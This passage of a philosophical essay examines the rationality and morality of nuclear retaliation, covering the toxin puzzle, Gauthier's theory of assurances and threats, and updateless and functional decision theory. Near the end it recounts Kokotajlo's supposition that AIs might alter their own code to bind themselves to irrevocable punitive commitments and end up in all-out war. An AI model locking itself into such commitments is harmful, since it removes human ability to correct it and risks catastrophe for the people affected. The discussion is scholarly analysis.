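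Gauthier also argued that if retaliating were irrational, rational people could not form the intentions they need. Kavka answers that they can do so by making themselves less rational, perhaps even by reading Gauthier. Gauthier objected that we would then have to call the same person both rational and irrational. Kavka sees no difficulty, since the person is rational at one time and irrational at another. He grants that people often do better by sticking to plans than by reconsidering every act, because it saves effort and helps them cooperate. But a rational person revises a plan when a lot is at stake and she learns something important, and a defender who has been attacked has learned that the threat failed.

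Gauthier's remaining argument was that rational people would do better if it were rational to retaliate, since they could then deter more effectively. Kavka replies that we can take any trait everyone agrees is irrational and imagine a billionaire who gives a fortune to everyone who has it and to nobody else. It might then be rational to try to acquire the trait, but the trait and the acts that come from it would still be irrational. An environment can reward irrationality, so doing well does not prove that someone is rational.

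Kavka thought the toxin puzzle refuted Gauthier conclusively. If you manage to form the intention to drink the toxin and the money is in your account, he argued, it was rational to form the intention but it is surely not rational to drink. This argument works only against people who share Kavka's judgment about drinking, and Gauthier does not.

### Commitments worth keeping

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defended drinking the toxin but gave up his defence of deterrence. He starts with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. He is about to retire to Florida and is indifferent to her, so once she has helped him he will gain nothing by helping her. If he always does what will have the best consequences from then on, he won't help her. She knows this,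 so she doesn't help him, and they both harvest alone. To get her help, he must sincerely assure her that he will return it, and he can't do that if he expects to have sufficient reason not to.

Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up. A farmer who keeps his assurances can get help that a straightforward maximiser can't. But it would be silly to keep every commitment. Someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if the friend would hardly mind. Someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to him, though, should pay, even if he realises afterwards that the owner would have taken $50. If people knew he backed out whenever he had offered too much, they would not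 trade with him.

The difference between these cases is in how the person would have done with no commitment at all. This gives Gauthier a procedure for deciding what to do:

1. Ask whether an earlier commitment is incompatible with any of the acts now available. If not, do whatever will have the best results from now on.
2. If it is, work out how well life will go if one keeps the commitment.
3. Work out how well life would have gone if one had never made a commitment of this sort.
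4. Keep the commitment if this leaves one at least as well off as having made none. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and one should do whatever is best now.

Drinking the toxin passes Gauthier's test because a person who forms the intention and drinks is better off than someone who never formed it. If the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, the $1 million prize leaves that person $900,000 ahead. Kavka instead compares drinking with not drinking that afternoon.

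To make this seem less mad, Gauthier imagines that you spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, it would be worth doing for a million dollars. Simply making up your mind to drink would be better still, since you would avoid the unpleasant night. A critic can agree with this and still think it irrational to drink, because the person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning. Gauthier answers that, on the critic's view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

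Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, is not persuaded that a rational intention makes the act rational. Levy points out that even if you made yourself a promise in forming the intention, the promise was meant only to serve your interests, and by the afternoon you serve them better by avoiding the pain. This is a good reply to someone who relies on the promise alone, but Gauthier can still say that a person who reasons like this will not get the million dollars.

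### Why threats fail the test

Gauthier's example of a threat involves two farms that share a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping with the shared stretch, knowing that her neighbour needs it and will maintain it alone. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair if she stops. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he will have no usable lane. He would rather maintain it alone, as he would have done had he never made the threat. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves him worse off than if he had made no commitment, so he should not do it.

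This is true of threats in general, because a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. An assurance has to be carried out after it has worked, so the farmer who has to return his neighbour's help has already benefited from it. If nation N retaliated, the total harm would be greater than if it had suffered the attack without ever having made a threat. A rational government would know in advance that it would have no good reason to retaliate, so it could not sincerely threaten to. Gauthier admits that this is "personally somewhat embarrassing".

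Gauthier could have kept his earlier view by asking only whether it was reasonable to make the threat, given what one knew at the time. But he now thinks that someone who carries out a failed threat is ignoring her later discovery that making the threat did not improve her life, whereas the farmer whose neighbour has helped him has made no such discovery.

The new test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Assuring his neighbour that he will return her help looks like a good bet, since

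0.80 × 8 + 0.20 × 0 = 6.4

But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so he would not keep it. He can sincerely promise only to help if things turn out well. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Accepting his conditional promise gives her an expected 0.80 × 10 = 8, which is less than 9, so she refuses.

To avoid this result, Gauthier allows people to adopt general policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may cost more than it brings in, but for Gauthier it is still rational if the policy has prevented enough other price cuts to leave the firm better off than it would have been without the policy. A policy can make risky assurances rational in the same way.

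It can't do this for what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for the disaster, so a rational person would not carry out the threat and, knowing this, can't sincerely make it. Full nuclear retaliation looks like such a threat for any government that cares about the people it would kill, or that expects to suffer a further attack in reply. Gauthier accepts that someone might therefore be unable to make the one threat that would have saved her. He thinks no account of rationality can guarantee that a person's acts will look best from every point in her life.

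### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier has not shown even assurances to be rational. Before the neighbour helps, the farmer benefits from being someone who keeps his word. Once she has helped, he benefits from no longer being that kind of person, and because he still has the same desires, he has every reason to change back. She can foresee this, so she won't help. Likewise, being a toxin-drinker is advantageous at midnight but not the next afternoon. Gauthier once suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that someone who would change back never had the most advantageous way of deliberating in the first place. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier has not described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem.

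Even if assurances survive this objection, they probably don't differ from threats in the way Gauthier first suggested. MacIntosh imagines someone who will make himself 80% likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. Your commitment looks like an assurance, but you might have to cooperate after he has failed to, which would leave you worse off than if you had made no commitment. It therefore fails Gauthier's test for the same reason a threat does, and so does the farmer's risky promise. The test separates commitments that might leave you worse off from those that won't.

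It is not obvious that rationality should forbid all commitments that might leave one worse off. Both the farmer who returns his neighbour's help and the leader who retaliates give up something they could have kept. The farmer is still better off than if he had made no commitment, while the leader is not. But MacIntosh asks why this difference should count for more than the expected results. For nation N, forming the intention removes nearly all of the expected harm. He suggests that Gauthier has stopped choosing intentions by their expected results and is instead trying to avoid the worst possible outcome. MacIntosh calls it "a tough call" which view of rational action is more intuitive.

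MacIntosh thinks, however, that he has a decisive argument against Gauthier's 1994 theory. A leader who can't form the intention to retaliate might be able to have himself brainwashed into it. MacIntosh argues that Gauthier must recommend this, because it would greatly improve the leader's prospects, and must also forbid it, because it would give him an irrational intention. Kavka and Lewis would not accept that this is a contradiction, since they think it can be right to give oneself an intention that is bad to carry out. But that answer is awkward for Gauthier, because his main complaint against his critics was that they require rational people to make themselves irrational.

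MacIntosh's own solution is that a rational person would change her desires before forming the intention. N's leaders, who want to minimise all harm, should come to want to minimise all harm except the harm they have had to threaten. Retaliating would then satisfy their new desires, and they would have no reason to change back. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change automatically, just as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence.

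This is close to the argument in Lewis's footnote, and Lewis would presumably say that the new desire doesn't fit with the leaders' other desires. In reply to a similar worry, MacIntosh says that the leaders can reasonably take a different attitude to harm they had to threaten, so they need not become total monsters. But even if he is right, the change only makes retaliating rational for them, as it is for the vengeful defender. Retaliating would still kill millions of innocent people, so the moral paradox remains.

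### Later explanations of the toxin case

*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009), a chapter of a 1999 book, starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later. They use these plans to organise their own lives and coordinate with others, so they need to know when to stick to them. Bratman proposes a "no-regret condition", which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide into two parts: you would be glad at the end if you stuck to the plan, and you would regret it if you abandoned the plan. Someone who resists a temptation usually meets both conditions, but someone who drinks the toxin will probably wish he hadn't. Bratman also holds that you may form an intention for the sake of its autonomous effects only if you expect that carrying it out will be rational, so he thinks you can't rationally intend to drink. He and Gauthier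 disagree because Bratman asks whether you would regret going through with the plan, while Gauthier asks whether you would have been better off without one.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, asks why forming the intention seems impossible, and not merely irrational. Kavka's explanation was that you know you will have no good reason to drink. But Rudy-Hiller points out that people can intend to do things they think they have no good reason to do, for example when they are weak-willed. He also discusses Alfred Mele's case of Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across, though he can choose whether to do it intentionally. Ted never drops an intention without a sufficient reason. Since he is going to drink the toxin anyway, he can easily form the intention and win the million dollars, despite having no good reason to drink.

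Rudy-Hiller concludes that you can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no motive that could explain your doing it intentionally. In Ted's case the intention itself serves as the motive, because he has no reason to drop it. Most people will have no motive for drinking. If this is right, some intentions to retaliate are easier to form than the intention to drink. A leader who thought retaliating would be unjustified might still expect an attack to make him angry enough to order it, and that anger would give him the motive he needs. But he would not be both fully rational and fully good, so Kavka could still say that a leader who was both could not form the intention.

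Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the perfect scanner with a lie detector that sometimes makes mistakes. You tell the examiner whether you intend to drink, and you may lie. In his example the prize is worth 1,000,000 and the illness costs 100,000. The detector recognises a true statement 90% of the time and a lie 80% of the time, which gives these expected values:

| | Tell the truth about your intention | Lie about your intention |
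|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| Intend not to drink | 100,000 | 200,000 |

So the best option is to intend to drink and say so. The detector doesn't have to be very good for this to hold. If it recognises truths and lies equally well, with probability *p*, intending to drink is better as long as

1,000,000 × *p* − 100,000 > 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*), that is, *p* > 0.55

Wapner considers the model a failure because its best option is to intend to drink, and a rational person can't form that intention. Such a person would have to settle for the best remaining option, claiming falsely that he intends to drink and hoping that the detector misses the lie. The model also leaves out the possibility that makes the offer so tempting, that someone could intend to drink, take the money and then change his mind, because it counts the illness against every outcome in which you intend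 to drink. Wapner estimates that real lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time, which is good enough for an experiment on whether people believe they would have to drink. He did not know of anyone who had tried it.

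## Choosing a policy before the event: updateless and functional decision theory

Kavka and Lewis judge retaliation by what it would bring about once the attack has come. They reason here like causal decision theorists, who hold that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. In the invented example, retaliating does another 50 units of harm and prevents none, so a causal decision theorist in charge of nation N would not retaliate. Before the attack, however, she would want a machine that retaliated automatically, as long as the rival knew about it. The machine would cut the expected harm from 60 units to 3, so it would be worth having if acquiring it did less than 57 units of harm.

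The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a similar problem on his blog, calls it uncontroversial that people should bind themselves in advance if they can. Someone who does this will later carry out the plan automatically, without deciding anything. But if N's leader has no way to bind herself, she knows that she won't retaliate, the rival may know it too, and she is left with the 60 units.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

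A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the same disadvantage without any killing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city, but only if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

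A causal decision theorist has nothing to gain by paying once he is in the city. He can work this out in the desert, so he can't honestly say that he will pay, and the driver leaves him there. If she misjudges 1% of those who will pay and 1% of those who won't, someone who will pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and someone who won't expects to lose $990,000.

By Gauthier's 1994 test, the hitchhiker should pay but N's leaders should not retaliate. Updateless and functional decision theory treat the two cases alike.

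### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory is the view that one should act on the policy that looked best before one had observed anything. A policy here is a rule that says what to do in each situation that might arise. Wei Dai proposed the theory, though not yet the name, in a blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm receives an input, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs this algorithm as one of its parts. The algorithm does the following:

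1. It considers every program that the universe might be, and finds the places where that program runs the algorithm, or something logically equivalent to it, on the input received.
2. For each possible output, it estimates how all these programs would run if the algorithm returned that output.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm never rules out possibilities that conflict with what it has seen. In Dai's example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains the AI nothing, but Dai's algorithm still gives tails the same weight as heads. If the AI starts with $100 and the predictor is always right, paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100, so the AI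 pays.

This case is closer to N's predicament than the hitchhiker's case is, because the AI gives up money in a situation where its willingness to pay has gained it nothing. By Gauthier's test, it should keep the money unless paying was part of a general policy that had already left it better off.

Dai later revised the theory so that the algorithm chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

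EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E*, U(*E*) is the utility of a history, and M(*f*, *E*) is how probable the history is if the algorithm implements *f*. It picks the best mapping before it receives any input, and afterwards simply looks up what that mapping prescribes.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it would be a mistake to imagine one of them showing a different answer while the other stayed the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Their formulas for causal and functional decision theory are

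CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for what she has observed and *V* for the value of the outcome. "Argmax over *a*" means the option *a* with the highest expected value. The "do" operator sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. In the first formula, the agent sets her physical act and takes her observation as given. In the second, she sets the output of her decision procedure for the observation *x*, and other people's earlier predictions of that output change with it. She uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, but not to update her beliefs.

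In their blackmail case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, a causal decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because if her decision procedure's output were "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never have run the program. She refuses even when she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 in expectation, less than the $1,000 payment. If the chance were above 0.1%, she would pay.

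### What the theories imply for N and for the toxin

Neither Dai's post nor the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares discusses Kavka, the toxin or nuclear retaliation, so what follows is inference. Suppose the rival decides whether to attack by predicting what N's leaders would do afterwards. The leaders' input is then "the rival has attacked". Under all the formulations above, they compare retaliating, which goes with 3 units of expected harm, with not retaliating, which goes with 60. They make this comparison the same way before and after the attack, so they retaliate. Choosing a whole policy rather than a single output gives the same result here. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version, but think it matters only in some problems with several agents.

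This reasoning works only if the leaders do not update on the attack. If they took the attack as settled and only then imagined their procedure giving different outputs, every possibility they considered would include the attack, and retaliating would look worse.

| Way of deciding | After an attack | In the toxin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Does not retaliate | Does not drink |
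| Updateless decision theory (both versions) | Retaliates | Drinks |
| Functional decision theory | Retaliates | Drinks |
| Fixing the procedure's output, but updating first | Does not retaliate | Drinks only if unable to tell whether the money has been won |

The scanner in the toxin puzzle has the same role as the driver. Its reading at midnight depends on what the person's decision procedure will output the next afternoon, and a procedure that outputs "drink" wins the million dollars. Someone who follows functional decision theory expects to have a reason to drink, so he can form the intention without tricks, whereas Kavka thought that no rational person could form it. In the same way, N's leaders could intend to retaliate without first making themselves irrational.

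### How well the rival has to read N

A real rival would sometimes misread N. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival reads N's policy correctly with probability *r* and otherwise takes it for the opposite one. As before, he attacks 2% of the time if he thinks N will retaliate and 60% of the time if he thinks it won't. The expected harm is then

- 150 × (0.6 − 0.58*r*) if N's policy is to retaliate
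- 100 × (0.02 + 0.58*r*) if its policy is not to

| *r* | Policy of retaliating | Policy of not retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.5 | 31.0 |
| 0.75 | 24.8 | 45.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.7 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 60.0 |

Retaliating is the better policy only when *r* is above about 0.61. When *r* is 0.5, the rival is guessing, so N's policy doesn't affect the chance of attack and retaliating only adds to the harm.

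The threshold of 0.61 is harder to meet than it seems, because the rival has to predict what N would actually do after an attack, not just know what N says or what weapons it owns. If both policies look like retaliation from outside, the attack rate is 2% either way and not retaliating does less harm, as with the bluff that Kavka had to rule out. A country whose arsenal deters merely by existing likewise has no reason to retaliate under any of these theories.

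The philosopher William MacAskill raised a further difficulty for functional decision theory in a blog post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning, for example by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Functional decision theorists ignore correlations of this kind. So on their view, if the rival judges N by its history or national character, N's leaders have no reason to retaliate, however accurate the rival is.

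MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive numbers might be computing something different or just using different notation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't yet know how to work out what depends on a decision in their sense. This uncertainty may be tolerable in a puzzle about boxes of money, but it is much less so if millions of deaths depend on whether the rival's analysts were modelling N's decision procedure or only extrapolating from its past.

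### Choosing what one knows to be worse

MacAskill's main objection is that functional decision theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows exactly what each option would bring should take the best one. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who is now dead put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. On MacAskill's reading, a functional decision theorist takes Left and burns to death, because people whose decision procedure outputs "Left" almost always find no bomb there and save $100.

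Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint about blackmail. Schwarz argues that if paying a dollar once would save you from ruin, and nobody will ever blackmail you again, you should obviously pay. The theory's defenders reply that people who don't pay rarely receive blackmail letters, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who has received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Likewise, after an attack, N no longer has the option of not being attacked.

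Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include how people come to face it. The bomb story includes a predictor and an error rate, so it implies many other cases in which the box was empty, and taking Left is the best policy across all of them. MacAskill had objected that it is silly to act on earlier beliefs. If you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees that you should choose hummus, because "choose whichever you turn out to like" was the best policy all along. An updateless agent can use what she learns, but she also considers how her way of responding to it affects other cases.

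Another commenter noted that the answer depends on what the simulated you sees. If the simulated you sees an empty box, then a bomb in the real one means that the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. N's leaders can't reason this way, because a rival considering an attack wants to know what they would do after seeing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision theory to dispositions and acts separately, so that the right disposition can lead to the wrong act, as Kavka and Lewis said about deterrence. Schwarz adds that agents who follow causal decision theory can also be built to resist blackmail, by giving them pride or a vengeful streak. For N, acquiring such desires would be Kavka's self-corruption,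 whereas a leader who follows functional decision theory needs no new desires.

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises, and the dispute has changed little since. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a long attack, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which argues, among other things, that people who accepted the theory would do badly if a government tortured them for accepting it. A reader answered that one can invent such a world for any theory, and that functional decision theory is meant to win in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they decide. Deterrence seems fair in this sense, since the rival cares only whether N will retaliate.

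A July 2026 blog post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating these verdicts as a matter of "cooperating with your past self", outside decision theory. This makes paying the driver easier to accept, but it looks like a weak reason to retaliate, because loyalty to one's past self would have to outweigh millions of lives.

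### Agents who ignore threats

The calculations so far assume that the rival responds to threats, but he may also be a functional decision theorist. N's threat resembles a blackmailer's, since carrying it out would hurt both sides, and a blackmailer's victim does best by being someone who doesn't give in. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 post, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade but not to threats. He thinks a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, which nobody gains by threatening.

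If the rival attacks 60% of the time whatever N's policy is, the expected harm is 90 with a policy of retaliating and 60 without one, so N's leaders would have no reason to adopt it. But the rival benefits from ignoring threats only if N predicts this and adapts to it. If N has already installed its machine, a rival who ignores it causes the catastrophe, so each side wants the other to adapt.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a danger of committing in advance. Agents who care only about consequences are "bullies", because they make threats that are likely to work, and "cowards", because they give in to credible ones. Each of two such agents therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to, and becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely.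 Their standards of fair division differ slightly, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. Nuclear powers could disagree in the same way about which acts count as aggression.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to foresee this and make better commitments, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking carefully. He thinks the rarity of costly fights among people today is little reassurance, since an AI could alter its own code to make itself unable to back down, which people can't do. He isn't certain the problem is serious. But when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

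In a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a defender of updatelessness denied that updateless agents are afraid of information and said that updatelessness keeps information from harming them. This is true of N's leaders if their original estimates were right, because they won't abandon a good policy when they learn of the attack. But if they wrongly believed that the rival would respond to threats, they will also find it hard to abandon a bad policy after that news.

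### Rational retaliation and innocent people

These theories give Gauthier's original conclusion a new basis. Retaliating can be rational for leaders who hate all harm and have no wish for revenge, because it belongs to the policy with the least expected harm. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory, but they don't share its exclusion of apocalyptic threats. An updateless agent doesn't ask whether she would have been better off had she never made the threat. If the rival reads N perfectly, the policy of retaliating is best as long as

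0.02 × (100 + *h*) < 60, that is, *h* < 2,900

where *h* is the harm that retaliation adds. N's leaders should therefore be ready to do up to 29 times as much harm as the attack itself. Kavka's conditions for a special deterrent situation rule out retaliation on this scale.

None of this shows that retaliating is permissible, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory of rationality, not of morality. A moral verdict requires a further premise, such as Lewis's claim that if someone's ends are good and urgent enough, whatever is irrational for him is also wrong. Lewis thought retaliation irrational, so he could hold this premise and still condemn retaliation. But anyone who accepts both his premise and functional decision theory must conclude that it would be wrong for N's leaders to spare the rival's civilians. Many people would take that as a reason to reject one or the other. The civilians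 can fairly say that they had no part in the attack, and that the policy's success in other possible outcomes does them no good.

Acquiring a disposition to retaliate is easier to defend than acting on it. Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, assumes that all-out retaliation is wrong and asks whether a leader may still become disposed to it if he is morally certain that this will prevent an attack. Pruss used to think not. He now compares the leader to someone in a maze full of deadly traps who can escape only by blindly obeying an expert over headphones. That person becomes disposed to shoot an innocent bystander if told to, but this seems permissible if he is morally certain that the expert is benevolent and will never give that order. Pruss is no longer sure it is permissible if there is a 10% chance that the expert is not so benevolent.
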